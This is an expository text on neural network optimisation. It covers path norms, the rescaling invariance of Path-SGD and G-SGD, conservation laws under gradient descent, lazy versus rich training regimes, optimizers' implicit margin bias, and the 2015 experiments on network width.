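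Let aⱼ be the norm of hidden unit j's incoming weights and bⱼ the norm of its outgoing weights. Rescaling the unit by cⱼ changes its share of the penalty to cⱼ²aⱼ² + bⱼ²/cⱼ². The arithmetic mean of two non-negative numbers is at least their geometric mean, so

cⱼ²aⱼ² + bⱼ²/cⱼ² ≥ 2aⱼbⱼ.

The two sides are equal when cⱼ² = bⱼ/aⱼ, which makes the incoming and outgoing norms the same. Since each hidden unit has its own factor, the smallest total penalty is

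2 Σ aⱼbⱼ.

In the example the minimum is 2(√37·√2 + √5·√17), or about 35.6. Neyshabur and colleagues use the same inequality for networks with a single output. At the minimum every unit has zero in-out imbalance. The same is true of any weights that minimise the loss plus a weight-decay penalty, since otherwise a rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the loss.

For the same network, the squared path norm is Σ aⱼ²bⱼ². Like the smallest weight-decay penalty, it depends only on the products aⱼbⱼ, but it adds up their squares rather than the products themselves. Replacing a hidden unit with two copies of itself, each with its outgoing weights halved, changes neither the function nor the smallest weight-decay penalty, because ab/2 + ab/2 = ab. But it halves the unit's contribution to the squared path norm.

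Rescaling does not change the path norm, but the path norm still depends on more than the function a network computes, because a wider network can compute the same function with a smaller path norm. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that, for networks with more than one hidden layer and any p above 1, limiting the path norm cannot guarantee good generalisation unless the width is also limited.

### Steepest descent in path space

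Gradient descent chooses the new weights w that minimise

η⟨∇L(wₜ), w⟩ + ½‖w − wₜ‖².

The first term is smaller the further w moves against the gradient, and the second charges for the distance moved. Path-SGD keeps the first term and measures distance by the change in the path vector:

η⟨∇L(wₜ), w⟩ + ½‖π(w) − π(wₜ)‖².

Neyshabur and colleagues describe this problem as hard to solve exactly. In some cases it has no solution. For example, for the two-weight network u · ReLU(vx) at (v, u) = (1, 1), with both gradients equal to −1 and η = 0.1, the quantity to minimise is −0.1(v + u) + ½(uv − 1)². If the weights are rescaled so that v grows and u = 1/v, the path value stays at 1 and the distance term is zero, but the first term, which comes from the linear approximation to the loss, falls without limit.

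Path-SGD avoids the problem by working out each weight's update as if all the other weights stayed fixed, then applying all the updates at once. If only weight e changes, by Δ, then each path through e changes by Δ times the product of the other weights on that path. The squared distance is Δ²γₑ, where

γₑ = the sum, over all paths through e, of the squared product of the other weights on the path.

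The best Δ minimises ηgₑΔ + ½γₑΔ², where gₑ is the gradient for weight e. Setting the derivative to zero gives the Path-SGD update:

wₑ ← wₑ − η gₑ / γₑ.

For a general p, one replaces the squares in γₑ with p-th powers and raises the sum to the power 2/p.

Neyshabur's thesis derives the same update differently. When only wₑ varies, the squared path norm is a constant plus γₑwₑ², so γₑ is half its second derivative with respect to wₑ. Path-SGD therefore resembles a simplified Newton's method that uses only the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, but it takes those derivatives from the squared path norm instead of the loss.

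The approximation ignores how the updates combine. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), updating either u or v alone would raise the output from 1 to 1.1, but updating both raises it to 1.21. This effect is larger in deeper networks, where more weights on each path change at once, and may require a smaller step size.

### Computing the factors

The factor γₑ for a weight from unit u to unit v needs the squared values of all paths up to u and of all paths from v onwards. The forward sums A supply the first part. A backward pass supplies the second: set B = 1 at every output, and at every earlier unit compute B(v) = Σ w(v→z)² B(z) over the units z that v feeds into. Then

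γ(u→v) = A(u) · B(v).

Each Path-SGD step runs these two passes, calculates the gradient on a batch as usual, and divides each weight's gradient by that weight's factor. The factors depend only on the weights, so they are calculated once per batch.

As before, the example network receives the input (1, 1), the step size is 1 and the gradient at each output is −1. The table shows the effect of one step on two of the first hidden unit's weights.

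| Weight | Network | Value | Gradient | γ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From input 1 | Original | 6 | −2 | 2 | +1 |
| From input 1 | Rescaled copy | 60 | −0.2 | 0.02 | +10 |
| To output 1 | Original | 1 | −7 | 37 | +0.189 |
| To output 1 | Rescaled copy | 0.1 | −70 | 3,700 | +0.0189 |

Each weight changes in proportion to its new scale. After the step, both networks output about 27.2 and 16.4, whereas one SGD step made their outputs very different.

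The method needs a small extension when several connections share one weight, as in convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at many positions in an image. Neyshabur sums γ over all connections that share the weight. Recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at successive time steps, need a second term because one path can use a weight more than once. Computing that term takes a lot of computation, but he proves that the update is invariant to every rescaling that keeps shared weights equal, whether or not the term is included.

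### Why Path-SGD is rescaling-invariant

Suppose one rescales a hidden unit by c, and let e be one of its incoming weights. Every path through e continues along one of the unit's outgoing weights, which is now c times smaller. The squared product of the other weights on each path is c² times smaller, so γₑ becomes γₑ/c². The gradient becomes gₑ/c, as the chain rule requires. The new weight in the rescaled network is therefore

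c·wₑ − η · (c²/γₑ) · (gₑ/c) = c·wₑ − c·η gₑ/γₑ = c(wₑ − η gₑ/γₑ),

which is c times the new weight in the original network.

In the printed proof, Neyshabur and colleagues omit the factor 1/c on the gradient and state that the gradient is the same in both networks. The first line of the proof therefore has c² in front of the gradient term, and the next line, which has only c, does not follow from it. The theorem is still correct, and their proof for the wider family of data-dependent methods includes the missing factor.

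For an outgoing weight, γₑ becomes c²γₑ and the gradient becomes c·gₑ, so the updated weight is 1/c times the updated weight in the original network. For any other weight, each path through it either avoids the rescaled unit or includes factors of both c and 1/c, which cancel, so neither γₑ nor the gradient changes. The two networks therefore remain equivalent after one step, and repeating the argument extends this to any number of units and steps.

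In the two-weight example with target 2 and step size 0.1, γ is u² for the incoming weight v and v² for the outgoing weight u.

| Start (v, u) | Gradients | γ for v and u | New (v, u) | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (10, 0.1) | −0.1, −10 | 0.01, 100 | (11, 0.11) | 1.21 |

From the second start, SGD overshot to 11.011.

The proof covers the update as written, and additions to it can break the invariance. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest combining Path-SGD with momentum or AdaGrad. Momentum preserves the invariance, but AdaGrad breaks it whether it is applied before or after the division by γₑ. Applying AdaGrad to the Path-SGD direction gₑ/γₑ removes the factor of c that the step needs, because AdaGrad's denominator grows in the same proportion as the direction. Applying AdaGrad first and then dividing by γₑ multiplies the step for an incoming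 weight by c² instead of c. Dividing AdaGrad's step by the square root of γₑ would give the right factor. Adding a fixed constant to γₑ, to avoid dividing by very small numbers, would also make the invariance inexact.

### Adding the data

The path norm does not account for the training data. A path counts fully even if no training image activates all its units, and an input pixel that is always black counts as much as any other. Neyshabur and colleagues generalise the norm to include the data, which connects Path-SGD with batch normalisation and the natural gradient.

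They give each unit v a complexity measure

γᵥ² = wᵥᵀ Rᵥ wᵥ,

where wᵥ is the list of the unit's incoming weights and Rᵥ is a matrix that one can choose in several ways. If Rᵥ is diagonal and contains the squared measures of the units feeding into v, then γᵥ² is the forward sum A(v), and adding it up over the outputs gives the squared path norm. If Rᵥ is the covariance matrix of the incoming signals, γᵥ² is the variance of the unit's input sum over the data. If it is their second-moment matrix, the average of their products, γᵥ² is the mean square of the input sum. Weighted averages of these choices give measures that depend partly on the data.

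There are two ways to train with each measure. The first is to train a new set of weights with SGD and divide each hidden unit's weights by its measure before using them, so that every hidden unit has a measure of 1. The second is to keep the ordinary weights and divide each gradient by half the second derivative of the total measure at the outputs, as Path-SGD does. The table, adapted from theirs, shows which measure and which way of training each known method uses. DDP stands for data-dependent path.

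| Choice of Rᵥ | SGD on normalised weights | Gradient divided by half the second derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, no data | Unit-wise path normalisation | Path-SGD |
| Covariance | Batch normalisation | – |
| Second moment | – | Diagonal natural gradient |
| Mixture of the first with either of the others | DDP-Normalisation | DDP-SGD |
| Invariant to rescaling single units | No | Yes |

Batch normalisation fits the scheme once one removes the scale it usually learns for each hidden unit. That scale is redundant in a ReLU network because the next layer can absorb it.

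The diagonal natural gradient divides each weight's gradient by the matching diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. For regression with squared error, this entry can be derived from the second-moment measure. As long as no unit switches on or off, each output is a linear function of any single weight, fₖ = a + b·wₑ, where b is the derivative of fₖ with respect to wₑ. Half the second derivative of the average of fₖ² is then the average of b². Summed over the outputs, this is the diagonal Fisher entry for a model that predicts the network's output plus Gaussian noise. Classification with cross-entropy has a different Fisher matrix, so the match is not exact there.

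In the two-weight network with input 1, the diagonal natural gradient method divides the partial derivatives by u² and v², as Path-SGD does. With input 3, it divides them by 9u² and 9v². So it corrects for the scale of the data as well as the weights, while Path-SGD corrects only for the weights.

The diagonal natural gradient also resembles Adam, but it divides by the average squared derivative without taking the square root, so rescaling a weight rescales its update by the same factor, as invariance requires. It uses derivatives of the outputs instead of the loss, so its denominator need not vanish as the errors shrink.

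The "No" for batch normalisation concerns a slightly different rescaling, which multiplies only a hidden unit's trainable incoming weights by c. SGD then takes a step that is c times smaller on weights that are c times larger, so the unit's direction changes about c² times more slowly. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that the gradient in such a network is at right angles to the unit's weight vector. By Pythagoras' theorem, a plain SGD step can only lengthen that vector, which slows later changes of direction.

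### How many directions are redundant

An optimizer that is invariant to rescaling could still be sensitive to other weight changes that don't change the network's function. To find out whether any exist, Neyshabur and colleagues counted the independent directions in which the weights can change slightly without changing any path value. For almost every choice of weights, there are as many such directions as hidden units, and rescaling each hidden unit separately accounts for all of them.

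The example network has layers of 2, 2, 2 and 1 units, with ten weights, eight paths and four hidden units. Small changes to the weights can move the path values in only 10 − 4 = 6 independent directions. In the large MNIST network, rescaling accounts for 8,000 redundant directions among 19 million weights, or about 0.04%. The harm rescaling does to SGD therefore comes from how strongly it distorts the gradient, not from the share of directions it accounts for.

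The count concerns path values, and the function may have further redundancies. For example, if a hidden unit receives only non-negative signals and its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it never switches on, so its outgoing weights can change without affecting the function. If the inputs produce enough different patterns of active units, rescalings are the only small changes that leave the function the same. The authors conjecture, but do not prove, that exceptions become rarer as networks grow. The count excludes swapping two hidden units because a swap is generally not a small change.

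### G-SGD and independent paths

The same count shows that path values depend on one another. In the example, the second hidden unit has incoming weights (2, 1) and outgoing weights (4, 1), so its four paths have the values 8, 2, 4 and 1. The first three values determine the fourth, which is always the product of the second and third divided by the first, so here it is 2 × 4 / 8 = 1.

In *G-SGD*, Meng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) use this fact to build an optimizer. For a network with m weights and H hidden units, they select m − H "basis paths" whose values are independent and determine the values of all other paths. G-SGD then trains the values of these basis paths.

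The method selects the paths by marking certain weights as the skeleton, so that each hidden unit has one skeleton weight coming in and one going out. The basis paths are those with at most one weight outside the skeleton. If the skeleton weights of the unit described above are 2 and 4, the basis paths have the values 8, 2 and 4. The remaining path is not a basis path because it uses two weights outside the skeleton.

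At each training step, G-SGD computes the ordinary gradients for the weights and runs the chain rule in reverse to convert them into gradients for the basis paths. This conversion takes little compute because each weight outside the skeleton lies on only one basis path. G-SGD then takes an SGD step on the path values and finds weights that produce the new values. Many rescaling-equivalent sets of weights produce the same values, so it holds one outgoing skeleton weight per hidden unit fixed. Suppose the three values above change to 10, 3 and 5. With the outgoing weight 4 fixed, the first incoming weight becomes 10/4 = 2.5, the second becomes 5/4 = 1.25, and the other outgoing weight becomes 3/2.5 = 1.2.

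In the two-weight example, the only path has the value uv = 1, and the gradient with respect to it is −1, so a step of 0.1 raises it to 1.1. G-SGD leaves u unchanged and moves (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) and (10, 0.1) to (11, 0.1), so both networks output 1.1. Like Path-SGD, it is invariant to rescaling, but it applies the change once rather than once for each weight.

The construction requires nonzero weights, and the fixed skeleton weights keep their signs throughout training, although Meng and colleagues found that the choice of signs did not affect their results. In residual networks, where some connections skip layers, they could build basis paths only within each block, because the skip connections prevent rescaling across blocks.

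Meng and colleagues consider Path-SGD incomplete because it still updates the weights one by one and only approximates steepest descent in path space, and because it treats all path values as separate although most depend on others. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, also object to the path norm itself because of this dependence, and propose a norm based on independent paths. Meng and colleagues also describe Path-SGD's computational overhead as very high, whereas its inventors put it at about one extra training example per batch.

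The first objection is correct, as the two-weight example shows. The second is weaker, because dependence between paths does not make it wrong to add up the changes in all of them. Each path still makes its own contribution to the output. Meng and colleagues also write that this dependence had gone unnoticed, but Neyshabur and colleagues had counted the independent paths in 2015, although they did not use the result to change Path-SGD.

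Using only independent paths also requires an arbitrary choice of which paths form the basis. Suppose the input to the unit above is (1, 0) and the loss depends only on the first output, with a gradient of −1. The output is then 8, the value of the first path. If that path is in the basis, a small step of size η raises the output by η. If the skeleton instead consists of the two weights equal to 1, the basis values are 1, 2 and 4, and the output is 2 × 4 / 1. The same step then changes all three values and raises the output by about 84η. Renumbering the inputs and outputs can therefore change G-SGD's step. Path-SGD requires no such choice, so G-SGD's advantage over it in Meng and colleagues' experiments need not come from a more faithful measure of distance between functions.

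## How the starting weights and the optimizer select a solution

When an optimizer takes very small steps, it keeps some combination of each hidden unit's weights constant throughout training. The optimizer determines which combination, and the starting weights determine its value, so together they restrict which solutions training can reach.

### What each method conserves

In the two-weight network u · ReLU(vx), with x and v positive, G denotes the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv. For squared error, G is the residual (the output minus the target) times the input. The gradient with respect to v is Gu, and the gradient with respect to u is Gv.

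Gradient descent with infinitely small steps, known as gradient flow, changes v at the rate −Gu and u at the rate −Gv. By the chain rule, v² and u² both change at the rate −2Guv, so their difference v² − u², the in-out imbalance, stays constant.

Sign descent is Adam without the running averages or the constant ε. It moves every weight at the same speed, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient. The absolute values of v and u therefore rise or fall together at the same rate, so |v| − |u| stays constant until one of the weights reaches zero.

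Path-SGD divides the gradient for v by u² and the gradient for u by v², so v changes at the rate −G/u and u at the rate −G/v. Both weights therefore change at the same relative rate, −G/(uv), and the ratio v/u stays constant.

| Method | Constant | Value from (1, 1) | Value from (10, 0.1) | Final (v, u) from (10, 0.1), for input 1 and target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | v² − u² | 0 | 99.99 | (10.00, 0.200) |
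| Sign descent | \|v\| − \|u\| | 0 | 9.9 | (10.10, 0.198) |
| Path-SGD | v/u | 1 | 100 | (14.14, 0.141) |

From (1, 1), all three methods end at (1.41, 1.41).

The law for gradient flow holds in much larger networks. Rescaling a hidden unit slightly leaves the loss unchanged, so the sum of each incoming weight times its gradient must equal the same sum over the outgoing weights. Under gradient flow, each sum is half the rate at which the corresponding squared norm falls, so the two squared norms change at the same rate. Du and colleagues prove that gradient flow preserves the in-out imbalance of every hidden unit in a fully connected ReLU network of any depth, for any differentiable loss. They prove a similar law for whole layers in convolutional networks.

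They also tested the law with finite steps on a network with three layers of weights, whose squared norms started at about 10, 1 and 0.1. After 10,000 steps of gradient descent, the squared norms were 55.5, 45.7 and 45.5. The difference between the first two grew only from about 9 to about 10, but their ratio fell from about 10 to 1.2. A fixed difference becomes smaller relative to the norms as the weights grow, which is why networks that start with small weights often end with layers of similar norm.

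### From different constants to different functions

In the two-weight network, the starting weights affect the final weights but not the final function, because fitting the example determines the only path value. With two inputs, the starting weights can also affect the final function.

The unit u · ReLU(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) is trained on a single example with input (1, 1) and target 2. Its path values are uv₁ and uv₂, and any positive pair that adds up to 2 fits the example exactly. The table shows where training with very small steps leads from three rescaling-equivalent starts, all with path values (1, 0).

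| Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Gradient descent | Sign descent | Path-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 10 | (1.50, 0.50) | (1.50, 0.50) | (1.65, 0.35) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1.65, 0.35) | (1.64, 0.36) | (1.65, 0.35) |
| (10, 0) | 0.1 | (2.00, 0.00) | (1.98, 0.02) | (1.65, 0.35) |

All nine runs reach zero training loss, but the resulting networks differ on new data. For the input (0, 1), gradient descent gives an output of 0.50, 0.35 or almost zero, depending on the starting weights, while Path-SGD gives 0.35 every time. The table shows that the starting weights and the optimizer determine which function the network learns, but not which choice is better, because the training example doesn't determine the correct output for (0, 1).

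To see why gradient descent behaves this way, write β for the pair of path values and v for the pair of incoming weights. Gradient flow changes β at the rate

−(u²I + vvᵀ) g,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to β and I is the identity matrix. Lebeurrier and colleagues call the matrix in brackets the path kernel. Rescaling changes this matrix but leaves β and g alone. When the outgoing weight is 10, the term u²I dominates and β moves straight down the gradient to (1.50, 0.50), the nearest pair that fits. When the incoming weight is 10, the term vvᵀ dominates and β can hardly move except along its starting direction, so it goes from (1, 0) to almost exactly (2, 0).

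In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) prove a general form of this trade-off for a linear network with one hidden unit. When many solutions fit the data, gradient flow reaches the one that minimises the sum of two terms, one that grows with the norm of β and one that favours solutions pointing in the starting direction. The in-out imbalance determines how much each term counts.

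### What erodes the trace of the start

With finite steps, gradient descent no longer conserves the imbalance exactly. One step takes v to v − ηGu and u to u − ηGv. Squaring both and subtracting gives

new (v² − u²) = (1 − η²G²) · old (v² − u²).

In the running example, with a step size of 0.1, the residual at (10, 0.1) is −1, so the first step multiplies the imbalance by 0.99, reducing it from 99.99 to 98.99. This step overshoots the target, so the residual is much larger at the second step, which reduces the imbalance to 18.6. The third step takes the incoming weight to about −49. The unit then outputs zero for the only training input, so its gradient is zero and training stops at a loss of 2, four times the initial loss.

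A step size of 0.01 avoids this failure and preserves nearly all of the imbalance. The first step takes the output to 2.0002 and the imbalance to 99.98, and the residual is then too small to change either much. In this example, a step size small enough for stable training is also small enough for the conservation law to hold almost exactly.

#### Steps at the edge of stability

For a range of step sizes between these two cases, the weights oscillate without diverging. Near a solution, gradient descent with step size η is stable only if the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the steepest curvature, is at most 2/η. Training often stays near this limit, known as the edge of stability. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, use an equation for the time-averaged path of the weights to study conservation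 laws at this limit. For the product of two weights, they show that oscillation moves the imbalance towards zero, and that the imbalance stops changing, generally at a nonzero value, when the oscillation stops.

For a target y and input 1, a stable solution at step size η can have an imbalance of at most 2√(1/η² − y²). With y = 2, the imbalance of 99.99 is within this limit for any step size below about 0.02. At a step size of 0.021, the limit is 95.2, so the output overshoots by growing amounts until the oscillation has reduced the imbalance enough for training to settle. Large steps therefore remove only part of the imbalance. The paper also analyses products of two matrices and ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but not deeper networks.

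#### Weight decay

Weight decay multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is the decay coefficient. This multiplies the imbalance by (1 − ηλ)², so the imbalance shrinks exponentially. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, it halves about every 35,000 steps.

Weight decay shrinks v² and u² by the same percentage, so it worsens the fit but leaves the ratio v/u unchanged. Gradient descent then restores the product of v and u by adding nearly equal amounts to v² and u², and repeating this moves the ratio toward 1. Path-SGD with decoupled weight decay does not move the ratio toward 1, because both parts of its update preserve it.

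Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive a formula that combines weight decay with finite steps. Weight decay shrinks the initial imbalance exponentially, while each step adds η² times the difference between the squared gradient norms of the incoming and outgoing weights (incoming minus outgoing). In the two-weight network this addition always reduces the existing imbalance, because the larger weight has the smaller gradient. In a larger network it can have either sign. They tested the formula on a much larger network, the deep image classifier VGG-16, trained without batch normalisation on a dataset of small photographs. The predicted and measured differences between the squared norms of two neighbouring layers matched almost perfectly over 100 passes through the data.

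#### Gradient noise

The factor 1 − η²G² also explains why training on small batches keeps shrinking the imbalance after the loss has stopped falling. At a minimum of the loss, G averages zero over all the training examples, but it usually differs from zero on a single batch, which makes G² positive. If G has variance C across examples and the batch size is S, the imbalance shrinks by an average fraction η²C/S per step.

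*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) derives the same exponential decay from a continuous-time model of SGD. The decay can be slow. For C = 1 and η = 0.01, the imbalance halves in about 7,000 steps with a batch size of 1 and about 700,000 steps with a batch size of 100.

In units with many weights, noise moves the weights towards a point where the gradient noise on the incoming weights equals the gradient noise on the outgoing weights. The norms of the two sets of weights are not necessarily equal at that point. Ziyin, Li and Ueda trained a ReLU network with 200 hidden units on synthetic data and found that the two layers ended with balanced noise but only roughly equal norms.

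Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that each set of rescaling-equivalent weights contains exactly one such balance point, possibly at infinity, as long as noise or weight decay acts on the imbalance. They conclude that SGD forgets its starting weights, whereas gradient descent without noise does not. They also qualify the 2023 paper's description of the effect of noise as equivalent to weight decay. The two agree for a pair of single weights, but in a two-layer linear network noise can leave the layers with unequal norms, while weight decay always equalises them.

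Noise can erase the effect of the starting weights only until the network fits every example exactly. At that point every example's gradient is zero, so the noise disappears and the drift stops. According to the 2024 paper, this case is irrelevant to large language models, which have too much training text to fit exactly. But a 19-million-weight network trained on 60,000 digits comes close to it, and the noise fades as the training loss approaches zero.

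*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) goes further and calls accounts of SGD based on conservation laws "questionable" unless the step size is infinitesimal. That judgement is reasonable for the end of a long, noisy run, but too strong for the early part of training. In the running example, the network fits the target at a step size of 0.01 with 99.99% of the imbalance intact. In Kim's language-model experiment with AdamW, the effect of rescaling was still large after 5,000 steps. The conservation laws are a good guide when the network fits its data before noise and weight decay have had much effect.

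### Lazy and rich regimes

The imbalance also affects how much the hidden units learn. A network can fit its data by changing how it combines the features its hidden units already compute, or by changing the features themselves.

Researchers use the neural tangent kernel to distinguish the lazy regime from the rich regime. To compute it for two inputs, one takes the derivative of the network's output with respect to each weight at both inputs, multiplies the two derivatives, and sums the products over all weights. The sum measures how much a small gradient step on one input changes the output for the other. In the lazy regime, the kernel hardly changes during training, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed, mostly random features. In the rich regime, the kernel changes substantially as the hidden units adapt to the data.

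Earlier work had linked the regimes to the overall scale of a network. If a network's initial output is zero, multiplying its output by a large enough number makes its training lazy and often raises its test error. Kunin and colleagues show that the relative scale of the layers also matters, including which layer is larger. They call a start upstream if the outgoing weights are larger than the incoming ones, and downstream if the incoming weights are larger. An upstream start makes the earlier layer learn faster. The start (10, 0.1) is downstream and (0.1, 10) is upstream.

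For a ReLU unit with incoming weights v and outgoing weight u, two rates explain the difference. The direction of v determines which inputs activate the unit, and it turns at a rate proportional to u/|v|. The size of the unit's contribution to the output, |uv|, changes at a rate proportional to u² + |v|².

| Start (\|v\|, u) | Rate of turning | Rate of change in size | Turning relative to change in size |
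|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 10), upstream | 100 | 100.01 | 1.0 |
| (1, 1), balanced | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| (10, 0.1), downstream | 0.01 | 100.01 | 0.0001 |

While gradient descent fitted the target in the two-input example, the incoming weights turned by about 18° with the upstream start, 12° with the balanced start and less than 0.01° with the downstream start.

In a linear network, every unit responds to every input, and turning a unit does not change that. From a strongly upstream start, a single linear unit has a nearly constant kernel, dominated by the term u²I, so training is lazy. In a ReLU network, turning a unit changes which inputs activate it, so a strongly upstream start can lead to rich training even though the weights move very little. From a strongly downstream start, a ReLU network at first changes only the sizes of its features. If changing the sizes is not enough to fit the data,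 the features begin to turn after a delay that grows with the imbalance.

Kunin and colleagues derive these regimes under gradient flow for linear networks and for ReLU-type networks with one hidden layer. Their theory does not cover deeper nonlinear networks or the effects of finite steps and noise.

Their experiments cover some of these cases. In one experiment, a wide ReLU network learned to imitate a narrow one from examples with 100 input features, and test loss was lowest when the starting weights were upstream and had a small overall scale. In other experiments, they made the first layer learn faster by dividing its starting weights by a constant. In networks without normalisation layers, they also multiplied the last layer's starting weights by the same constant so that the network initially computed the same function.

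When the first layer learned faster, networks needed fewer examples to learn an artificial hierarchical task, and the first filters of image classifiers looked more like edge detectors. A small Transformer trained on modular arithmetic also began to generalise sooner after memorising its training examples, although the change affected less than 6% of its weights. The hierarchical task result concerns how well a network generalises from a given amount of data, while the modular arithmetic result concerns how soon it generalises.

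### Why some unbalanced starts help and others fail

Neyshabur and colleagues tested a different kind of imbalance in 2015, so their finding that unbalanced starts made SGD train much worse does not necessarily conflict with these results.

Neyshabur and colleagues rescaled randomly chosen hidden units by large factors. This is a downstream change for those units, so their incoming weights turn more slowly. Kunin and colleagues, by contrast, found benefits with upstream starts.

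The 2015 starts also rescaled units by different amounts, which makes the step size hard to choose. With input 1 and target 2, a unit with zero imbalance is stable at its solution for step sizes up to 0.5, but a unit with an imbalance of 99.99 needs a step size below 0.02. A network containing both units must use the smaller step size, so the balanced unit trains at one twenty-fifth of the speed it otherwise could. Kunin and colleagues instead changed the scale of whole layers, so units in the same layer kept similar scales.

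A large imbalance requires very small steps whether it is upstream or downstream, because the curvature at a solution depends on u² + v², which is the same for (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). The theory in *Get rich quick* does not include this restriction, because gradient flow has no step size. A moderate upstream imbalance shared by a whole layer can therefore help, while large, irregular downstream imbalances do harm. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither experiment varied the direction, size and irregularity of the imbalance separately, so we do not know how much each contributed to the 2015 failures.

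### Which margin each optimizer favours

Different optimizers can also reach different solutions in models with no hidden units, and therefore no weight rescaling. The clearest results are for linear classifiers, which predict the sign of w · x. They are trained with the logistic loss ln(1 + exp(−y w · x)) on examples labelled y = 1 or −1. If some w classifies every example correctly, the data are linearly separable. Making such a w longer always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without bound and only their direction can converge.

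The margin of w is the smallest value of y w · x over the training examples, divided by the norm of w. The direction with the largest margin depends on which norm is used. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any weight.

Suppose the training data consist of (2, 1) with label 1 and (−2, −1) with label −1. The direction (2, 1) has the largest ℓ2 margin, and (1, 1) has the largest ℓ∞ margin. Both directions classify the training data perfectly, but they classify the new input (1, −1.5) differently, since it scores 0.5 with weights (2, 1) and −0.5 with weights (1, 1). Gradient descent from zero moves along the gradient, in the direction (2, 1). Adam divides out the size of each gradient component, so it moves along (1, 1).

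| Optimizer | Limiting direction for a linear classifier | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Largest ℓ2 margin | Separable data, logistic loss |
| AdaGrad | Depends on the data, the start and the step size | Constant, sufficiently small step size |
| Adam, using all examples at each step | Largest ℓ∞ margin | A general class of step-size schedules, with ε negligible |
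| Adam, using one example at a time | Depends on the data; sometimes the largest ℓ2 margin | General description only when the average of squared gradients has a very long memory |
| Signum | Largest ℓ∞ margin | Any batch size |

*The Implicit Bias of AdaGrad on Separable Data* (2019) proves that AdaGrad's denominators settle at finite values as the gradients vanish. From then on, AdaGrad behaves like gradient descent with a separate fixed step size for each weight. The early gradients determine these step sizes, so the starting weights and the initial step size can influence the limiting direction. In this setting, plain gradient descent has the same limiting direction from every start.

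Two results conflict on which margin Adam maximises when it uses all examples at each step. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the largest ℓ∞ margin, and contrasts this with a 2022 result by Wang and colleagues that adaptive methods approach the largest ℓ2 margin, as gradient descent does. The difference comes from the constant ε in Adam's denominator. On separable data the gradients shrink towards zero, so any fixed ε eventually dominates the denominator, and Adam turns into gradient descent with momentum. This never happens if ε is negligible. With the default ε, it happens only once the gradients are around 10⁻⁸, and most training runs stop long before that. The ℓ∞ result is therefore probably more relevant to ordinary runs that use all the data at each step.

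Most runs use small batches, however, which can change the result. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, using one example at a time, provably approaches the largest ℓ2 margin. Adam's denominator then averages the squares of separate gradients instead of squaring their average. If all the features have the same absolute value, every weight gets the same denominator, so Adam moves in proportion to the averaged gradient, much as gradient descent does. Signum, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, approaches the largest ℓ∞ margin whatever the batch size.

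Muon's update has equal singular values. It is the direction of steepest descent when we measure a step by its largest singular value, just as the sign of the gradient is for the ℓ∞ norm. By analogy, we would expect Muon to favour a large margin relative to the largest singular value of the weight matrix, but the proofs for Adam and Signum do not cover Muon.

Results on margins in deeper models mostly concern gradient descent. The ℓ2 result has been extended to deep linear networks and to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous. For homogeneous networks, the theory uses the norm of all the weights together. It guarantees only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, which solutions with smaller margins can also satisfy.

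The margin results and the conservation laws are consistent in the limit of infinite training time. Gradient flow keeps v² − u² fixed while v and u grow without bound, so v/u approaches 1 and the initial imbalance becomes negligible. But this takes far longer than any real training run. Starting from v = 10 and u = 0.1, with input 1 and label 1, v is still about 2.4 times as large as u when the output reaches 50 and the logistic loss is about 2 × 10⁻²².

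## The 2015 comparison of SGD, AdaGrad and Path-SGD on four image datasets

In theory the optimizer can affect which solution a network reaches, but the theory does not give the size of the effect on real images. In 2015 Neyshabur and colleagues compared SGD, AdaGrad and Path-SGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. An earlier experiment on network width had led two of them, Behnam Neyshabur and Nathan Srebro, to suspect that the optimizer affected test error.

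### Test error in wider networks

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 4 to about 4,000 units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They shrank the images to 100 pixels, so an MNIST network with H hidden units had 110H weights, more than the 50,000 training images once H passes about 455. They used no weight decay or dropout. They modified the loss to be zero for wide margins and trained until it was exactly zero.

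On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the networks grew beyond that size, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the images. Since training error was already zero, the wider networks had smaller generalisation gaps. The textbook expectation was that test error would fall at first, as wider networks became able to represent the right function, and then rise once they could also fit chance patterns in the training sample.

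Neyshabur and his co-authors then tried to cause overfitting by using only 2,000 training images from each dataset, averaging the results over five runs. Wider networks may have done better in the first experiment because the true labels are complicated and wider networks could approximate them more closely. To rule this out, they trained a small network (4 hidden units for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10) on all the images, including the test images, and replaced every label with that network's prediction. A network of the same small size could then represent the labels perfectly, yet test error still fell as they added units past the point of zero training error. The same happened when they also changed 5% of the labels at random. Weight decay lowered test error slightly, but wider networks still did better.

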